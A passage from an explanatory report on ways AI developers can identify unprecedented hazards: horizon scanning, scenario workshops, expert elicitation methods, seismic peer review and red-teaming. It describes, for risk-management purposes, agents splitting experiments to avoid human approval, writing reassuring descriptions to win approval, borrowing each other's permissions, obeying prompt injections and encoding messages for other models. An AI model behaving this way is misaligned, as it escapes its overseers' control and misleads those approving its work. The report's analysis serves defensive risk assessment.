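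Another 2016 issue was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 rules it out for at least 16 years. Anyone scoring the scan as a set of predictions would count this as a failure, because the fishing did not happen. It would be a success if the warning helped bring about the agreement, but the authors accept that they cannot determine whether a scan affected what happened to an issue.

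The 2014 paper has better evidence of influence in one case. American food safety rules had encouraged "sterile farming", in which growers keep wildlife away from crops, and the 2012 scan listed this as an issue. The paper reports that federal regulators became aware of the possible effects on nature partly through that listing and partly through later research. Its source is a personal communication, so an auditor would want to see a document from the regulators. The claim is still the right sort to check because it names a decision, the people who made it and the issue that reached them.

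### Scanning for AI hazards

In July 2025 the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement at the same time, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that at the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such providers, "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They praised the office's staff but said there were few of them and they constantly faced urgent deadlines. The experts recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

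The same thing can easily happen inside a company, where managers may assume that someone is scanning because everyone reads the news. Reading counts as a scan only when one person has working hours set aside for it and has to write down what they noticed and show it to someone else.

Some public bodies have a procedure for horizon scanning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes its own in *TechSonar* (2025). Staff from its technology unit and "trend correspondents" from the policy, supervision and artificial intelligence units propose candidate technologies. A task force of technology, legal and policy experts then chooses a shortlist, and subject experts write a report on each trend.

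Like Sutherland's scan, EDPS's *TechSonar* separates collecting candidates from choosing among them, but it draws on a much narrower group. Its page describes the reports as based on the "collective intelligence" of EDPS's own staff. They know data protection law well and can meet often, but they are likely to notice mostly what matters to a data protection office. An AI developer that scanned with only its own employees would have the same problem, and those employees would also all have an interest in the company's success.

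Other recent exercises resemble horizon scans but start from known risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 listed risks. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* draws on an expert group to discuss ten priority risks, including sophisticated cyberattacks and concentration of power. Both can help a company decide what deserves attention, but they have the usual limits of published lists.

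### Building contrasting futures

A horizon scan identifies separate changes, but the danger may come from two of them together. Scenario workshops explore these combinations. Koessler and Schuett describe a common method in which participants pick a few driving forces, the events or trends that will most shape the future in question. They combine these in every consistent way and write a story about how each combination could come about. Then, in the same workshop or another, they identify which risks each scenario would create or make worse.

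Two driving forces produce a grid of four futures. In Koessler and Schuett's example about competition in the energy industry, one force is whether the government directs the industry or leaves it alone, and the other is whether natural gas develops favourably. If the order of events matters, participants can instead draw an event tree, which branches on whether each event happens and leads to different futures.

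Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI developers start from driving forces such as technical breakthroughs, the open release of models, regulation, and relations between the United States and China. They also suggest starting from emergencies, such as a leaked model or one that has escaped onto the internet, and asking what would happen next. A leak might let people use the model for many purposes its developer would have refused. Working from driving forces makes use of whatever information exists, even if there is little. But the method gives no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

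Each added uncertainty also multiplies the number of possible scenarios. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (UK Government Office for Science, 2023) builds its scenarios for 2030 from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. Even two possibilities for each would give 32 combinations, but the report describes five scenarios. In one, developers openly release highly capable but unpredictable models, and in another AI disappoints. Five is a sensible number to discuss, but whoever picks them largely decides which hazards a workshop could find.

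In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, included four scenarios in a report on AI agents. According to Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* (2026), the ICO also analysed what agents could already do and which technical developments to expect, and identified data protection risks specific to agents. Starting from current capabilities helps keep the scenarios plausible, but may also keep them too close to the present. Koessler and Schuett advise writing scenarios for several periods, from a few months to several years ahead, and the longer periods could help correct this.

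### An invented workshop

The fictional developer from the pre-mortem could use a workshop to look beyond its current plan, in which people approve all large experiments and only the company's own agents use the shared storage. Suppose a scan has picked up two signals. Other laboratories are starting to let AI agents approve routine work, and a supplier has announced that its agents will soon be able to work inside its customers' systems. The participants turn these signals into two driving forces, combine them into four futures, and derive one hazard from each.

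| | Only the company's agents | Other companies' agents as well |
|---|---|---|
| **People approve experiments** | Requests grow faster than the staff, who begin to approve them out of habit. | Staff approve an experiment without seeing the part that another company's agents will run. |
| **Agents approve experiments** | The approving agents have the same blind spots as the agents that proposed the work, so a dangerous experiment passes every check. | A dangerous experiment is running at several companies, and none of them can stop all of it. |

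The top-left future is the current plan. Its hazard is worth listing, but a pre-mortem could have found it. The top-right future resembles the pre-mortem's story in which agents avoided human approval by splitting up an experiment. The response to that story was to check the agents' combined activity. That check would not catch an experiment divided between companies, so this is a separate idea under the sorters' rule.

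The future at the bottom right also resembles the lost weekend, when an engineer did not know who could authorise stopping all the agents. Giving someone that authority would solve the engineer's problem, but if the agents belonged to five companies, nobody would have the power to stop them all. Before their agents connected, the developer would have to agree with the other companies on who could do so.

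All four hazards came from just two forces, and different forces would have led to different hazards. If the participants had chosen the price of computing power and the number of customers, they would have learned about the company's finances but probably little about its agents. The reasons for choosing the forces therefore belong in the session record along with the stories.

### Stories and probability

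Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen exactly as described, but often makes it feel more likely, because the details explain how one event leads to another. This can mislead the people who wrote it. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance of happening.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested how added detail affects professional forecasters' probability estimates. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't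 be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the forecasters seem to have treated that reason as extra evidence.

Considering many scenarios can also distort experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) had experts work through detailed possibilities for the future of particular countries. They became more open to futures they had previously dismissed, but the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100%. A scenario workshop can therefore help experts identify hazards while making their estimates of how likely those hazards are less reliable.

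A company can get the benefit of scenarios without most of the harm by using the workshop only to identify hazards. Someone should estimate their probability later, from a short description of how the harm would come about, without the story. This also makes hazards less likely to be dismissed too easily, because a reader who finds one detail of a scenario absurd may reject everything in it. For example, the hazard "no company can stop all the connected agents" remains worth considering even if the supplier in the story goes bankrupt.

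Dates make a scenario easier to check. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes the development of very advanced AI and gives a month or year for many events. In early 2026, the authors graded its claims about 2025 and judged that progress on the measurable claims had been slower than in the scenario, while most of the descriptive claims were on course. They were grading their own work, but anyone can check the same claims.

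Such a grade applies only to claims whose dates have passed. The early part of a scenario may concern sales and test scores, with the catastrophe two years later. Getting the sales right is some evidence that the writers understand the industry, but little evidence about whether the catastrophe would follow. The dates of warning signs are more useful for a risk register. Koessler and Schuett point out that if events keep occurring as a scenario implies, a company can treat them as a warning. The invented developer could record that the supplier's agents might connect by March, name the person who will check, and agree to reconsider whether to stop the agents if they do connect.

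### Records, and how the techniques become empty

A serious scan leaves a record of dated signals. For each signal, the record can include its source, who submitted it, its first and second scores, notes from the discussion, and the reason for keeping or dropping it. The dropped signals are especially valuable to an auditor because they show what else the panel saw at the time. A panel that dropped nothing was probably not very selective. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* offers a prototype checklist for scans of health technology, which includes the period covered, the data sources and the intended users. An AI developer could report the same information in half a page.

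The record of a scenario workshop should list the driving forces participants considered (including those they rejected), the assumptions behind each future, and the hazards identified in each future. If the record contains only descriptions of the futures, the participants may never have asked what could go wrong in them.

Scanning most easily becomes an empty exercise when its only output is a newsletter. Every month someone collects twenty links about AI, adds a sentence to each and sends them to four hundred colleagues. The links may be excellent, but nobody has to respond to them, so a reader who notices the first sign of a disaster can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it. Unlike the AI Office, where nobody had the job of scanning, a company with a newsletter has someone scanning but nobody responsible for deciding what to do about the results.

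Scenario workshops fail to test a plan when the organisers choose futures that suit the plan they already have. For example, the four futures might combine high or low demand with strict or loose rules. The company would launch the agents in all four, perhaps at different prices, so the workshop would only confirm the plan. An auditor can look for at least one future in which the plan would have to change or stop. In the invented workshop, the futures with other companies' agents meet that condition, because the developer cannot stop agents it does not own.

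## Structured expert elicitation

A scenario workshop can identify hazards that have never occurred without showing how likely they are. To estimate their likelihood, a company can use structured expert elicitation, in which organisers question specialists under fixed rules. These rules cover who answers, what each person sees of the others' answers, and how the organisers combine the answers.

Organisers can ask experts to name hazards or to rate hazards already on a list. Rating can change how much attention an existing entry in the risk register gets, but it leads to a new entry only if an expert, in explaining a rating, mentions a hazard that the list lacks. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the best-known method, the Delphi technique, but they class it as a way to analyse risks, mostly by collecting forecasts, rather than to identify them. An auditor can usually tell from the questionnaire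 whether a company used it to find new hazards ("How could these agents cause serious harm?") or to rate listed ones ("How likely is each of the following?").

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed Delphi in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. The experts answer questionnaires anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public or lose face by changing their mind.

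Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical Delphi method. The facilitator first asks each panellist an open question about which issues matter, then merges the answers into a single questionnaire. Panellists give a number for each item, such as a probability, and then see the panel's median and its quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the estimates. They can revise their numbers, and the facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain, still anonymously, why they disagree with the majority. The rounds continue until the estimates change little, and the final median or mean becomes the panel's judgement.

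The open round of a Delphi study is where panels can identify hazards. Rowe and Wright report that organisers usually replace it with a fixed questionnaire because that is simpler for everyone, and that experiments on Delphi always do so. The evidence for Delphi is therefore about how well panels make estimates and doesn't show whether they can identify hazards.

The evidence that Delphi panels improve estimates is fairly good. Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi panels did better than ordinary groups, one in which they did worse and one tie. Compared with simple averages of estimates from people who had no contact with one another, the panels did better in twelve studies, worse in two and tied in two. Many of the participants were students, and some of the questions came from almanacs, such as the diameter of Jupiter, so the answers could be looked up.

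Rowe and Wright also offer practical advice, based on their interpretation of patchy research. They suggest using five to 20 experts from different fields and running about three rounds after the open one. They prefer asking about frequencies rather than probabilities. The invented developer would therefore ask experts in how many of 1,000 such deployments the agents would cause serious harm. This wording may help experts think more clearly, but it does not provide data from actual deployments.

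### Learning or conformity

Estimates usually move closer together over the rounds. The final numbers look the same whether panellists learned from one another or the minority gave in to the majority.

Rowe and Wright tested this in their own earlier experiment. Some participants answered the questions again without feedback, some first saw the group's averages, and some first saw other people's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer, and their accuracy improved most. The others made larger changes, which did not tend to bring them closer to the right answer. If a company circulates only medians between rounds, its experts are therefore likely to converge without learning much.

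Bolger and Wright's *Improving the Delphi process* reviews research in social psychology and concludes that anonymity doesn't remove all pressure towards consensus. Panellists may, for instance, treat another person's confidence as a sign of status, even though confidence is not a valid sign of expertise.

In a more recent experiment, people mostly kept their answers rather than conforming to the majority. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. Each participant then saw six to 18 other answers with reasons, and two-thirds of those answers always contradicted their own. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve overall.

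Participants may still have learned something from the reasons. On eight of the ten questions, most participants started with the right answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 people start right and 30 start wrong, and that seven in each group change their minds. Accuracy stays the same, but 23% of those who were wrong have changed, compared with 10% of those who were right. Equal numbers of changes in each direction therefore suggest that the reasons had some effect, though it could not have been large. The participants were members of the public answering questions about the news, so experts may behave differently.

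Expertise also seems to affect whether panels become more accurate between rounds. Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 study in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel improved on questions in their own fields and got worse on others. This is a concern for unprecedented hazards because it isn't obvious whose field they belong to. A security specialist and an economist might each defer to the other on how thousands of agents would behave, when neither may know much about it.

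Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to hold further rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus when panellists have solid grounds for disagreeing. An auditor should give little weight to a chart of converging estimates by itself. The auditor needs to read what panellists wrote when they changed their estimates, and look for reasons such as "I had not considered that the agents share storage" rather than comments such as "adjusted in line with the group".

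### The IDEA protocol

The ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which keeps estimates private but lets the experts talk to one another.

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and looks for evidence, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Asking for the two limits first discourages people from settling on one number and adding a little either side.
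- **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence, argue about why they differ and check that they have understood the question in the same way. They do not have to agree.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of values.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, often a plain average.

The discussion is good at exposing confusion over wording. Suppose experts are asked how likely the agents are to run a dangerous experiment. One expert may count only experiments that hurt someone, while another also counts those that staff stop in time. Their estimates could be far apart even though they agree about the hazard. Talking can clear this up quickly, whereas in a written Delphi the confusion could go unnoticed through every round.

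Discussion also brings back some of the problems that Delphi was meant to avoid. Rowe and Wright compare Delphi with the nominal group technique, which, like IDEA, puts a discussion between private estimates. Some studies found that the discussion made groups more accurate, others found no notable difference, and one favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright suggest that the most vocal or eloquent members may have too much influence. IDEA's private second estimate lets people disagree with those members, but what they heard in the discussion can still influence them.

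IDEA starts from a question somebody has already written, so it is mainly a way to rate hazards. It can still reveal a new one when experts explain their estimates, provided someone records the explanations as well as the numbers.

### Weighting experts by their answers

A plain average treats all experts as equally good at estimating. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers write "seed questions" about quantities that they know and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

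With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect one true answer to fall below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The model compares an expert's actual counts with these and gives a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Again with invented figures, an expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. A second expert, whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, is badly overconfident and scores about 0.0001, because half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have held nine-tenths of them.

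Scoring calibration alone would reward experts who gave uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative their ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give zero weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' estimates for the questions with unknown answers.

The seed questions need to resemble the real ones, or the test measures the wrong skill. Organisers can ask an expert on volcanoes about past eruptions, but a hazard without precedent has no past cases, so they have to ask about related events instead. The invented developer could ask in how many of 1,000 test runs its agents exceeded a spending limit. Someone who knows the agents well would probably answer this better than others, but might be no better at judging whether the agents will one day do something that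 no agent has done before.

Another reason for doubt is that expert opinion, as Rowe and Wright report, is more useful for assessing the present than for predicting change. Seed questions about today's agents test how well experts assess the present, but the company needs experts who can predict change. AI also changes quickly, so a good set of questions may be out of date within months. The questions can still identify experts who are wildly overconfident about everything. But an auditor should ask how the organisers chose the questions before accepting that a heavily weighted expert is the best judge of an unprecedented hazard.

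### What an average leaves out

Suppose the invented developer asks three experts how likely its agents are, within a year, to run a dangerous experiment that the person who approved it did not understand. They answer 1%, 5% and 30%. With equal weights, the average is (1 + 5 + 30) ÷ 3 = 12%. If the seed questions lead to weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 30) = 5.1%.

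If company policy requires the board to discuss any such risk above 10%, the weights given to the experts' estimates determine whether the board discusses it. The organisers should therefore choose the rule for combining estimates before they see any. An auditor can check that the rule is dated earlier than the first answers.

The expert who answered 30% explains that the developer retrains its agents every month on records of work that people approved. Experiments described in a reassuring way are more likely to get approval, so reassuring descriptions become more common in the records, and each new version of the agents gets better at writing them. After a year, people still approve every experiment but understand fewer of them. Neither of the other experts had thought about retraining, and it was not among the 38 ideas from the pre-mortem.

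This expert's reason may be the most valuable thing the developer learns from the exercise, and nobody could recover it from the 12% or 5.1% figures. Three experts who all answered 12% for familiar reasons would have produced the same equal-weight average. The expert's weight of 0.1 is not evidence against the reason, because it reflects only how the expert did on questions about quantities. Whether the developer retrains its agents on approved work is a separate question that someone can check in an afternoon.

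Whatever the organisers do with the number, they should send the reason, as a new idea, to the people who decide what enters the risk register. They should also show it to the other two experts and ask again. The expert who answered 1% may now say 20%, or may explain that the developer removes the agents' descriptions before retraining. Either answer is more useful than an average taken before the experts had considered the same facts.

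It also helps to ask for less precise numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that when historical data are scarce or absent, assessors should place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions. On such a scale, 1% and 5% could share a band and 30% would fall in the next one up. A register entry that gives both bands, with the assumption about retraining that separates them, is more honest than one that gives only 12%, and its owner can see what to look into. Merging the bands would again hide the disagreement, including the minority view.

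### The MIT study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a large Delphi study that started from a fixed list. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the study, which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the domains they knew about, so the number of experts per domain ranged from 34 to 163.

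For each domain, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and one another's anonymous comments, in line with Rowe and Wright's advice to share reasons as well as numbers.

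The panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. According to Saeri and colleagues, the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, five domains stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, puts the 18 domains first among its findings. The numbers are alarming, but they are averages of what people believe, not frequencies, and according to the paper, small changes to the definitions could move a domain across the 10% line. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and such people may be more worried than other experts, according to the paper. It also cites research in which specialists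 often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. A company that wants to know how likely a catastrophe is should treat the figures with caution.

The averages also conceal disagreement. The range of 16.9% to 26.4% that the paper gives around the 21.5% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual answers, so it doesn't show that the experts nearly agreed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and that disagreement was greater in some domains without past cases, such as AI that pursues its own goals. The study did not test for consensus on these probabilities.

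It did apply a consensus rule to the experts' ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%. The difference may not be important, but an auditor verifying a claim of consensus would have to find out which figure the researchers had used.

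The experts apparently could not add a risk to the list, since Saeri and colleagues describe no step for it. Even when the experts named their three greatest concerns, they chose from the same 24 risks. The researchers took the list from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They wanted categories that covered everything and did not overlap. A longer list would also have been hard to manage, because the experts already had to rate each risk under two sets of assumptions and then judge many groups and industries.

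The experts had some room to object in written comments. One asked for a new category for people such as those refused a loan because a bank used biased AI, although the existing category of "affected stakeholders" arguably covered them. Others struggled to rate harm to AI systems themselves, because the scale described only harm to people and institutions. In response, Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of the main charts and warned readers not to take the ratings as a sign that the issue is unimportant, but they did not change the list.

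One of the 24 domains was "multi-agent risks", which includes collusion and failures that spread from one agent to another. The category is so broad that a developer reading it would not have known to look for isolated agents setting up a message board. To learn about that kind of hazard, the researchers would have had to ask the 109 panellists who claimed expertise in multi-agent risks which specific hazards they had in mind.

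A developer cannot use the study as evidence that it searched for unprecedented hazards, because the study did not set out to find any.

### Outside reviewers in earthquake studies

Nuclear power provides the fullest precedent for outside checking of expert judgement. A plant must withstand earthquakes too rare to have been recorded at its site, so engineers rely on experts to judge which faults could move and how strongly the ground would shake.

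In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the electricity industry's research institute each ran a large study estimating this hazard for plants in the central and eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites often differed widely. Much of the gap came from one of Livermore's five experts on ground motion, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others' and dominated the average. Livermore later questioned its experts again under an improved procedure, and its averages fell considerably.

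In this case, scrutiny from outside the original panel led to a different answer. This shows that a single expert can dominate an average, just as the 30% estimate contributes 10 of the 12 percentage points in the invented example. It does not show that the outlying expert was wrong about the ground.

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose procedure is also called SSHAC. The committee's 1997 report concluded that many of the worst pitfalls in such studies came from how people ran them, not from the science. It set out four levels of study, which the regulator has since developed in its own guidance.

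| Level | How the study gathers expert views |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reads the published research and makes its own assessment. |
| 2 | The team also contacts individual experts to ask about their data and models. |
| 3 | The team brings experts together in workshops, where they present and challenge one another's models. |
| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel of experts who each make their own assessment, and then combines the assessments. |

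Higher levels cost more and suit sites where more is at stake or experts disagree more. At every level, the study must represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes views that are less likely but still defensible.

Under this duty, the team has to consider any technically defensible interpretation, even if no participant supports it. The committee originally referred to the views of the informed technical community, and later guidance refers to what is technically defensible. The team can leave out an interpretation that the evidence rules out, however strongly someone believes in it, but has to explain why.

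The procedure also separates roles that experts often mix up. A proponent argues for a particular model, a resource expert presents data without taking sides, and an evaluator must weigh all the models fairly, including rivals to their own. The same person may take more than one role but must say which one they are in. In an AI company, the head of a product team could usefully argue that the product is safe, provided someone else is the evaluator.

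The team usually puts each model on its own branch of a diagram called a logic tree and gives it a weight, rather than averaging the models at the start. The team can still calculate an average at the end, but readers can see which models went into it and how much each contributed. For the three experts' estimates, one branch would assume that retraining makes the agents' descriptions less reliable, and another that it does not.

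At Levels 3 and 4, a participatory peer review panel follows the study from the planning stage. Its members attend the workshops, read drafts and send written comments, which the team has to answer. They review the process as well as the science, so they can object that the team ignored a competing model or that a proponent took over the evaluation. At the end, they write a letter saying whether they are satisfied with both the process and the science.

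The main advantage of this arrangement is that reviewers can ask for changes while the work is still under way. A reviewer who sees only the final report can't get a missing expert invited to a workshop held a year earlier. The disadvantage is that reviewers who spend years with a team may come to share its assumptions. A favourable closing letter is therefore weaker evidence than the written comments and the changes that followed them. If the panel only asked for things the team already wanted to do, an auditor can't tell whether the panel could have asked for anything else.

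AI developers could not copy the whole procedure. The larger earthquake studies take years and cost millions of dollars, and a developer may release several models in that time. Seismologists also share a well-tested theory of how the ground shakes, which gives them some basis for deciding which views are defensible. Experts on AI agents have a much weaker basis, so estimates of 1% and 30% might both be judged defensible. SSHAC studies also assess a hazard that is already known, ground shaking. A workshop may add an overlooked fault, but it does not look for new kinds of hazard.

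The participatory review could work on a smaller scale. The hypothetical developer could invite two outsiders to watch its experts' discussion, read the reasons behind the estimates and comment in writing before the register closes. If the register showed only "12%", the outsiders would know that the experts' argument about retraining had been left out, and could ask about it while the experts were still available to answer.

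## Red-team input

Red-teamers can test a system and find evidence of behaviour that nobody expected, while people in a pre-mortem, workshop or expert panel can only imagine what it might do. But a developer can test a model for months and send hundreds of results to its engineers without adding any hazards to its risk register.

### Attacking a model and attacking a plan

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams to challenge its own assumptions. Red teaming in computer security stayed closer to the original idea. From the 1980s,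 the National Security Agency used teams of pretend attackers to look for weaknesses in classified systems.

AI developers mostly use "red team" to mean people who attack a model to make it behave harmfully. Majumdar and colleagues think this is too narrow. They want red teams to attack the plan as well, starting before development begins, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, what the system must never do, and what new problems it could create. Lawyers and managers can ask these questions as well as engineers can. The argument rests on security experience, not an experiment, but it fits the evidence from pre-mortems that people struggle to see flaws in their own plans.

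The invented developer's plan says that if the new research agents misbehave, staff will bring back last month's version. A red team asks someone to demonstrate this, and the old agents cannot read the notes the new ones have left in the shared storage. Bringing them back would halt all the research, so staff would be reluctant to do it. Attacking the model would never have revealed this problem, because the model is not misbehaving. The twelve people in the pre-mortem might have thought of it, but they knew the plan well and could easily have assumed that the old version could be brought back.

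An auditor who reads that a company "red-teamed the deployment" therefore has to find out what the red team attacked.

### Listed risks and open-ended testing

People who attack a model may be testing a risk that is already on a list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes such a test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful to whoever owns the register's entry on prompt injection, but the test could not have revealed a new hazard, because the organisers had decided beforehand what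 counted as a success.

Open-ended red-teaming looks for behaviour that nobody has listed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as testing that does not restrict exploration to predefined risk categories. The paper gives the example of models that can take in very long documents. Such a model can pick up dangerous knowledge about biological weapons during a conversation, whereas an analyst might have assumed that it could use only knowledge from its training. This is a new route to a known harm, and a precaution that covers only the training data would not address it.

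In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that exploratory testers get open-ended instructions and can try what they like, while structured testing may come with set subjects, threats and reporting formats. Their best example of a novel risk comes from tests of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. It sometimes unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A tester working through a list of forbidden requests could easily have missed this, because the user had not asked for anything forbidden.

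Testers working from a list can still find a new kind of hazard, but they need somewhere to report it. If the form offers only the listed categories, a tester who hears the model copying a voice has to file it under one of them or leave it out. Auditors can't learn much about a company's search for unprecedented hazards from its statement that it used red-teaming until they have seen the testers' instructions. This is presumably why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores open-ended testing separately.

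### From a finding to a hazard

A tester reports that a particular agent did a particular thing, while a register entry describes a source of harm that could show up in many ways. Somebody has to identify the source of harm behind the tester's finding, and companies often skip this step because a finding looks like a bug and they already have an efficient way of dealing with bugs.

In a harmless, invented example of a finding, each of the developer's research agents has its own permissions, and one is not allowed to use the office printer. A tester asks that agent to print a seminar timetable. It writes a request in the shared notebook, and another agent that has permission reads the request and prints the timetable.

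Suppose the tester files a repair ticket saying "agent printed without permission". An engineer decides that the agent should have had printer access all along, grants it and reruns the test. The agent now prints the timetable itself, so the engineer closes the ticket. The fix is sensible, but it hides the hazard, which is that agents can still borrow one another's permissions. The test will keep passing because the agent no longer has any reason to ask for help with the only task anyone tests.

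The other route starts by describing the behaviour in terms that someone who had never seen the printer would understand. In this case, an agent that lacked permission for an action got it done by asking an agent that had permission.

Next, someone identifies the wider class the behaviour belongs to. A useful class here would be "agents can pool their permissions, so the limits on each agent do not limit the group". "Agents misuse printers" is too narrow to matter, and "agents evade controls" is too broad to act on. The tester can check the class by predicting another case, for example that an agent not allowed to edit the staff calendar can get a meeting moved. If the prediction holds, the class is probably real; otherwise, the printer behaviour may have been a quirk.

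Then someone compares the class with the register. Suppose the closest entry is the divided experiment from the pre-mortem, for which the planned response was to check the agents' combined activity. But a borrowed permission may involve only one action of ordinary size, by an agent authorized to take it. Checking combined activity would not reveal anything odd, so the register does not cover this class.

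The finding therefore needs an entry as well as a ticket. The response might be to check the permissions of the agent that makes a request as well as those of the agent that carries it out. The entry will also prompt somebody to consider the more serious version, in which an agent that isn't allowed to start experiments gets another agent to start one. Security engineers have long known a similar problem in ordinary software, so the hazard is probably not unprecedented, but it was missing from the developer's register. If the register had already covered this class of hazard, a ticket would have been enough, with a note on the existing entry that testers had now seen it happen.

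OpenAI does something similar to this comparison. According to Ahmad and colleagues, after a round of red-teaming the company checks which examples fall under its existing policies and whether those examples violate them. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. This makes someone look beyond the single example. But a policy describes correct behaviour, and in the printer case both agents followed their own rules. One never touched the printer, and the other had permission to use it. A reviewer looking only for violations could close the case as working as intended.

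OpenAI asked wider questions after two of its own findings. Staff connected a model's voice imitation with fraud and impersonation, required the model to use only preset voices, and built tests to detect when it strayed from them. Earlier, after red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built tests of whether one model could encode a message that another could read. That question is much more important than whether GPT-4 knows a particular code.

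People may also disagree about whether a finding is a problem. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic, Claude's developer. In a customer-service test, a passenger asked to change flights on a cheap ticket, which the airline did not allow, and the test expected the model to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. Anthropic called this "insightful (and legitimate)", and a passenger would agree. Someone who keeps a risk register for research agents might put it in the same class as the divided experiment, because the rules permitted each step but the steps together got around a restriction. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company that is pleased with a result is less likely to ask what else belongs to its class, so it helps if different people sort the findings and announce the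 model.

### Choosing testers and giving them access

Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal teams usually make the first choice of what to test, because they know the model best. Outside experts can then narrow or widen that choice. For GPT-4, the company prioritised natural science, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the staff's expectations influence which experts are invited. If staff expect biological hazards, they will invite biologists, who are then likely to find hazards of that kind.

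Outside testing can be specialised. Under biological capabilities, OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.5 lists evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI, a US government body, as well as a bounty programme. These specialists are the right people to test a listed risk. They may also notice something unexpected, but only if their contracts leave them time to follow it up.

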